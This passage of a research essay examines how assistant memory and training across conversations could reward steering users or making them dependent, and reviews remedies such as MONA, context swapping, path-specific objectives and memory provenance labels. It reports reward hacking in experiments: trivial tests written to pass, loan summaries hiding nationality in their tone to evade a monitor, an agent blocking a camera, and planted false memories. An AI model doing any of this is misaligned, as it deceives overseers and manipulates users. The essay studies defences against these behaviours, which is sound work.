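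Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the persuasiveness of the replies from 1 to 5. With the small Qwen 2.5 3B model, the score rose from 3.25 without any memory to 4.10 with the full system. When the library was removed and the other memories were kept, the score fell to 2.56, lower than with no memory. The stronger GLM-5.1 scored 3.52 on its own, 4.68 with a simpler system that only kept running summaries of past conversations, and 4.74 with the full system. A capable model may therefore need little more than an ordinary memory of someone to become more persuasive with them.

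MERIT shows that a memory store can hold a personal guide to persuading someone, even without training after release. An ordinary assistant could build a rough version of this if its notes recorded which kinds of argument a user accepts. However, GPT-5 chose replies for their immediate persuasiveness, not for whether they would make the customer easier to persuade the following year. The share of customers who accepted an offer stayed between 70.4% and 83.3% over the simulated decade, and Kirti and colleagues don't claim that it rose as the system learned more. The customers were also simulated, so the scores measure what one language model treats as persuasive, not how real customers would react.

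### The missing experiment

*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) has some of the parts needed for a direct test of steering. It uses reinforcement learning with simulated users to train two small models to make better use of memory, so that users don't have to repeat their preferences, and measures the models' performance over 20 sessions. A test of steering would also need simulated users whose standards the assistant could influence, and the researchers would have to look for a loss in early ratings followed by a gain in later ones.

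One experimental design trains two copies of the same model on simulated users who keep coming back. Each copy writes notes after every conversation, and copy A reads its own notes in the next one. Copy A's replies can also make the user more trusting or more dependent, and so affect later ratings. For copy B, the simulator resets the user's attitude after each conversation and replaces the new notes with ones written by the original model, before this training. Copy B therefore can't gain anything later from what it does now.

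Both copies then talk to new users whose attitudes and notes do carry over between conversations. In the earlier example, a plain answer scored 0.7 in each of two conversations, while an awkward steering answer scored 0.6 and then 0.9. If copy B's ratings stay flat like the plain answer's, and copy A's start lower and then rise above them, copy A has learned to give up reward now for more later. If copy A's ratings start at 0.8, it might simply be flattering users for immediate reward, as the three-week study would suggest.

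An early loss followed by a later gain could still be good for the user, as with the question about the long commute. To check, the researchers could ask a stranger, as suggested earlier. A second simulated user with the same needs but no previous contact with the assistant would also rate the later replies. If only the returning user rates them highly, the assistant has probably changed that user's standards.

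The researchers should run the whole experiment with two rules for assigning credit. Under the first, each reply gets credit only for its own conversation's rating. Under the second, it also gets credit for the ratings of later conversations. The second rule is necessary even if nobody would use it in a product. If the model doesn't learn to steer users under either rule, the training method may be too weak, as it seems to have been in Williams and colleagues' ten-step trials. If the model learns to steer only under the second rule, that would be evidence that scoring conversations separately protects users. Repeating the experiment under both rules without the notes would show how much memory adds.

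*MIMESIS* (2026), which trains language models to play users, cautions that its results may not transfer to people, and that simulators built on different models may share the same biases. A study with real people could therefore add a fourth week to the three-week design, in which everyone switches to the same neutral assistant and rates its answers. If people who had used the sycophantic version rated those answers differently from the other participants, the earlier conversations would have changed how they rate answers. A cross-conversation return would reward or punish that effect.

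## How could training avoid rewarding harmful carry-over?

Developers can stop rewarding harmful carry-over, but the simplest methods also stop rewarding patient, useful help. Suppose an AI language tutor has three possible replies. A plain answer scores 0.7, and the next lesson also scores 0.7. A hard exercise scores 0.6 because it annoys the student, but the student learns from it and rates the next lesson 0.9. Telling the student that they would be lost without the tutor also scores 0.6, and the student again rates the next lesson 0.9, but this time because they have become easier to please.

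Scoring each lesson separately ranks the plain answer first, with the exercise and the remark tied behind it. Adding the scores from both lessons moves the exercise and the remark ahead of the plain answer, 1.5 to 1.4, but they are still tied with each other. A developer would want the exercise first and the remark last, and the ratings alone can't produce that order.

Researchers have proposed cutting the link between conversations in the training data, having a judge predict later effects instead of using later ratings, and excluding from the reward only the gains that come from changing the user's attitudes. Developers can also limit the memory store itself.

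### Training on memories from elsewhere

The most direct remedy is to train on conversations the model had no part in. Jin and colleagues did this with old ChatGPT logs, so the model's new replies could not change the later messages. A developer can do the same with memory by giving the model notes that a different model wrote. The carry-over term in the gradient is then zero, even if someone mistakenly adds up the ratings of several conversations.

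The tutor's exercise gets no credit either, since the student in the log never did it. The model also can't learn which notes are worth saving. After release, it will have to work with its own notes, which may look quite different from the ones it trained on. Logs also go out of date, and a company that wants fresh ones will probably collect them from its own users, which restores the link.

### Moving users between versions

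Krueger and colleagues tested context swapping, which keeps a live environment but moves learners between copies of it, so the next learner to arrive gets any benefit from the previous learner's actions. No learner should return to the same copy before the next round of selection.

For an assistant, this would mean sending each user to a different version on each visit. Suppose a company runs ten versions and only version 1 makes the remark about being lost without it. Version 1 scores 0.6. On their next visit, its users go to version 2, which gives them a plain answer and gets the 0.9. Version 1 looks like the worst of the ten, so the company drops it.

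Swapping users between versions works less well if the versions share the habit, which is likely when they come from the same base model and similar training data. If all ten make the remark, each scores 0.8 after the first visit, because each receives users whose ratings another version has already raised. A version that stopped would score 0.9 and win, but perhaps none does. When the company then compares these ten with last year's plain-spoken ten, it finds 0.8 against 0.7 and keeps the habit. If the versions are copies of a single model and later ratings count towards earlier replies, swapping achieves nothing, because the higher ratings reinforce the same weights whichever copy the user meets.

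It would also be worse for users, who would notice the assistant's manner changing from visit to visit. Either their notes would move with them and carry one version's influence to the next, or users would have to explain everything again.

Swapping failed in the simulated news site, where the audiences drifted apart. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) reran that simulation and found that swapping slowed the drift in users' tastes at first, because the recommenders learned more slowly. Later, swapping made the recommenders more accurate, and tastes ended up drifting further than they would have without swapping.

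### Foresight from a judge

Google DeepMind's MONA keeps the short horizon and asks a judge to supply the foresight. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In situation s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A, the approval, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning would use the rewards the agent actually went on to collect in place of r_A.

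For the tutor, a teacher could read each reply and estimate how much it will help. If the teacher gives the exercise +0.2 and the other two replies nothing, the exercise scores 0.8, the plain answer 0.7 and the remark 0.6, which is the order the developer wanted. The teacher doesn't have to recognize the remark as manipulative, as long as they see no particular good in it.

MONA's theorem on control incentives relies on causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show what affects what. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) showed that the quantities an agent could have an incentive to control are those on a path of arrows from its action to a reward that counts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a path runs from today's remark, through the student's attitude, to next week's rating. Under MONA, next week's rating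 doesn't count towards today's reply, so the path reaches no reward that counts.

But approval does count, so under the theorem the agent still has an incentive to win over the judge, for instance by making an exercise sound more useful than it is.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the short horizon doesn't have to make the agent less capable. If approval equals the future reward the best possible policy would collect from that point, MONA finds a policy that is optimal over the whole task. If it equals the future reward an expert would collect, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Real approval falls short of both, so these results only show what MONA could achieve if the approver's judgment were that good.

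### Three experiments

The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent would write one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent got a lower training score but did better on high-quality tests that it hadn't seen.

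The loan experiment comes closest to a memory store, because the model writes a note in the first step and relies on it in the second. The model summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

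The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, and the monitor almost never objected. The ordinary agent had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully when she was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the application, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply and MONA's did not. An assistant that writes notes for its own later use could hide information in the same way, and a user reading the notes would see nothing wrong.

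The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game after the first box, unless the agent blocks its view with the other box and then pushes in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates from the DeepMind team's released results for neural-network agents:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
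|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also corrected an agent that always cheated at the start. So it doesn't work merely by keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

### A grader that sees who came back

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision from each summary, and used the resulting score as approval for the summary. The optimization was otherwise as short-sighted as before, but the agent cheated again, learning to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to favour the right nationality.

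A chat company would recreate this problem if it showed its grader whether the user came back. Suppose the grader adds 0.5 for a return within a week. If 40% of students return after a plain answer and 70% after the remark about being lost, the plain answer averages 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.90 and the remark averages 0.6 + 0.35 = 0.95. Training now favours the remark, even though each reply still gets only one score.

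Hiding the return visit from the grader may not be enough. The MONA paper describes a range of ways to construct approval, from using the overseer's own prediction, at the safe end, to replaying the real outcome, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. Delegating the prediction to someone better at it falls in between. In the loan task, for example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and bet that the summary would score well, without mentioning that this was cheating.

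A grader model trained on old records of who returned would be a predictor of this kind. It could score a needy remark highly because such remarks used to bring people back, even with no data on what this user did later. For MONA to help, the judge has to assess whether the reply is good for the person, but people who have learned to predict retention are assessing whether the user will return.

### What MONA leaves unsolved

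MONA can't fix flattery that pleases the user immediately, and the three-week study suggests that much sycophancy works this way. A developer using MONA would still need other methods to reduce sycophancy. Anthropic describes its own efforts to do this as a separate area of work on users' well-being.

A good judge is also hard to automate. In Camera Dropbox, the approval was calculated using the ideal strategy. Heath replaced this calculation with simple classifiers trained on examples. The best of these runs never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and most were not repeated, so it is unclear whether longer training would bring back competence, cheating or both.

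MONA's effect also depends on the size of a step. If each reply is a step, MONA discourages the agent from setting up the next reply as well as the next conversation. If a step is a whole conversation, the agent can still gain by manipulating the user within it. The DeepMind team advises using the largest step that the judge can evaluate accurately, which might be small for a long, emotional conversation.

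MONA will also miss good strategies that the judge doesn't understand. The paper's example is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. Partly for this reason, the team thought in early 2025 that developers didn't yet need MONA and should monitor for cheating instead. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures are intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them. Slow influence on a dependent user seems to fit that description fairly well.

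### Ignoring gains that pass through the user's attitudes

A path-specific objective credits the agent for real later results, except for the part produced in an unwanted way. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt divide the world into robust and delicate parts. Something is delicate if its right value is hard to specify and deliberately changing it can easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs are an example.

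The method scores an action a by the total reward that would follow if the agent did a while the delicate part of the state developed as it would have under some default action ā. It maximizes U(a, Z_ā), where U is the total reward and Z_ā is the course of the delicate state under the default.

Suppose the student's French is robust, the student's attitude to the tutor is delicate, and the plain answer is the default. The exercise keeps its full score of 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, because the gain came through better French. The remark scores 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, because the next lesson would have earned the usual 0.7 without the change in attitude. The plain answer stays at 1.4. The exercise now ranks first and the remark last, which is the right order, and this time no teacher had to foresee that the exercise would work.

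The paper's example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person to get the larger reward. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the path, so it expects no reward from the short way and takes the long one.

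But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the shorter route. The researchers regard this as sensible adaptation, which it often is in the ice cream example. For a chat assistant, this training objective wouldn't encourage making a user dependent, but it could reward taking advantage of a user who already is.

On the simulated news site, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated users' tastes as delicate and tried three ways of estimating how those tastes would have developed by default. All three reduced the drift in tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat, because the simulated users always came to like what they saw. Removing the incentive to change tastes keeps people safe only if side effects are unlikely to hurt them. The researchers call this condition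 stability and don't know how to prove it.

### Which changes in a user count?

The same experiment shows that the method's effect depends on what the designer calls delicate. The researchers did not count users' loyalty as delicate because they thought a site may fairly win loyalty by giving good service, and, as expected, their method had no effect on how loyalty changed. For an assistant, loyalty is close to what people worry about. Someone may come back every day because the advice is good or because they no longer ask anyone else, and a single loyalty variable would cover both.

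Calling everything in the user's mind delicate doesn't work either. Knowing French is a state of mind, so the tutor would get no credit for teaching it. Trust in the assistant is even harder to classify, because it may lead one patient to follow sound advice and finally take their tablets, and another to stop seeing a doctor. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision, and developers must make it before they start training with this method.

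A path-specific objective also needs a number that nobody can observe, because no student does the exercise but keeps the attitude of a student who didn't. The researchers note that, beyond a single step, experiments can't establish such quantities without further assumptions. A simulator can compute them, but then the protection is only as good as the simulated student. So for now, path-specific objectives are more useful for describing what a developer should want than for training a chat assistant.

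### Limits on the memory store

A developer can also leave the training of replies alone and restrict what memory can do, starting with the reward for writing notes. Memory-R1 and similar methods reward a note when it helps answer a question with a known answer, and a developer can keep that reward instead of switching to users' later ratings. The reply before the note should get none of this reward. Accuracy is a limited standard, since a note such as "User relies heavily on advice" can be true and still encourage the assistant to exploit that reliance in the next chat.

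If a system records where each note came from, it can also act on that information. Motwani (2026) tested this in *Ask, Forget, Repair* against outsiders who plant false memories. Six models each went through five runs of 60 simulated office sessions. Each run contained 30 planted items, such as a false bank account for a supplier.

With no defence, the planted items later caused a wrong action in 2–93% of cases, depending on the model. Labelling untrusted memories for the model cut this to 0–1% for four models, but only to 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama 4 Maverick. When the surrounding software enforced the labels by asking the user before acting on an untrusted memory, attacks succeeded only when the simulated user approved a bad request.

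Even with no attacker present, every model under enforcement got only 86% of requests right without asking the user anything, 3 to 14 points lower than with no defence. Labels without enforcement lowered some models' scores more, by up to 30 points. The system sometimes merged a user's own statement with an outside document, and the merged note inherited the untrusted label and eventually expired. Products that merge and rewrite memories, as ChatGPT and Copilot do, would face the same problem.

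For carry-over, the most important label would show whether the user said something or the assistant inferred it. Software could then hide an inference such as "User wants the assistant's opinion before deciding anything" from the grader until the user confirmed it. Motwani didn't test this, and it wouldn't catch cases where the assistant has already made the user dependent, because the user will confirm the note now that it is true.

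Letting users read and edit their notes has the same weakness. It works well for clear errors, such as a wrong diagnosis or a job the user has left, and less well for a flattering description that the user is happy to keep. Frequent questions also wear people down. Motwani cites research suggesting that people become less careful with approval requests when they are repeated.

### Turning memory down

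Users may want an assistant to remember them but sometimes answer as if it didn't. *Controllable Memory Usage* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SteeM, a system built to allow this. The researchers rate how heavily an answer depends on memory from 1 (mostly general knowledge) to 5 (closely tied to the user's past work). They use the term "memory anchoring" for what they found in other models, whose answers mostly scored 4 or 5 whatever the instructions. Asking those models for a fresh look barely helped.

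SteeM trains a model on requests that imply a desired level. If the user wants level p and a judge model rates the answer D, the reward is

−|D − p| + task score + general quality score.

All three parts concern a single answer, so this training gives no credit for influencing later conversations. The researchers tested SteeM on invented research and tutoring projects. The table gives the average distance between the requested and delivered levels.

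| Model | Untrained | Told the exact criteria | SteeM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.57 | 1.40 | 1.13 |

An average error of more than one point on a five-point scale is still large. In a small human study with the larger model, people agreed with the intended order of two answers 77% of the time, compared with 65% when the model had only been told the criteria. SteeM did worst at revising a student's existing work and best at explaining concepts, where it can more easily ignore the history.

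Hiding some of the memories did nearly as well as SteeM. A judge preferred SteeM's answers 58.6% of the time with the smaller model and 51.7% with the larger one. Huang and colleagues argue that hiding memories can lose a fact the user needs, such as a deadline, while SteeM can keep the deadline and drop the old plan.

A low setting would limit the damage from a bad note. It would also let users check the assistant by asking about the same job offer with and without their history. But someone has to choose the setting, and people who rely on a personalized assistant may be the least likely to ask it to answer without their history.

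### What companies tell their models to do

Developers also write down how their assistants should treat users. An earlier summary of OpenAI's Model Spec includes "avoiding steering users with an agenda". Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. OpenAI has an internal test that checks whether ChatGPT avoids responses that might reinforce such dependence, and it expects future models to meet the same standard. The company also reminds users to take breaks during long sessions and has set up an expert council on well-being.

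These rules have exceptions and change over time. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separated fixed rules from defaults that users or developers could override. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the document around five values, including human agency and care, and relied more on the model's judgment in cases the instructions don't cover.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the character it wants Claude to have. The document plays a central part in training, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

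A written rule can instruct the model and also set what a MONA-style judge approves of. For example, the judge can evaluate a single reply on whether it leaves the person better able to manage without the assistant. But a rule about replies doesn't control how a company picks its next model. If the reply grader penalizes dependence and the product team then releases whichever version brings back the most users, the two work against each other, and the published rules don't show which has more influence.

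### What a tutor or a health coach would lose

How much is lost by excluding later results from training depends on whether anyone can measure the benefit without asking the user. A student of French can take an exam that someone else marks, and a person with high blood pressure can wear a cuff that takes its own readings. Making either of them fonder of the assistant won't by itself raise the mark or lower the reading. So looking at long-term results is most useful and least risky for developers in cases like these.

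Even here, rewarding individual replies for the result would be risky. A tutor could teach only what is in the exam, and Heath warns that a medical system could raise its measured performance by ordering unnecessary tests, each defensible by itself. A more cautious approach is to use exam marks or readings from many people to correct the judge. If students whose tutors set hard exercises do better in June, teachers can learn to rate such exercises higher in September. The assistant then benefits from long-term evidence without being rewarded for its effect on any particular student. However, it learns more slowly, and it won't discover a teaching method that its judges fail to appreciate.

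No exam shows whether advice about friendships, careers or grief helped. The only long-term signals a company has are whether the person came back and how they rated the next conversation, and the assistant can improve both by making the person depend on it. Leaving those signals out of training loses less than it seems to, because they were never good evidence that the advice had helped. For these conversations, the safest approach now available is to have a judge score each reply separately on whether it is good for the person, and to reward notes only for accuracy.
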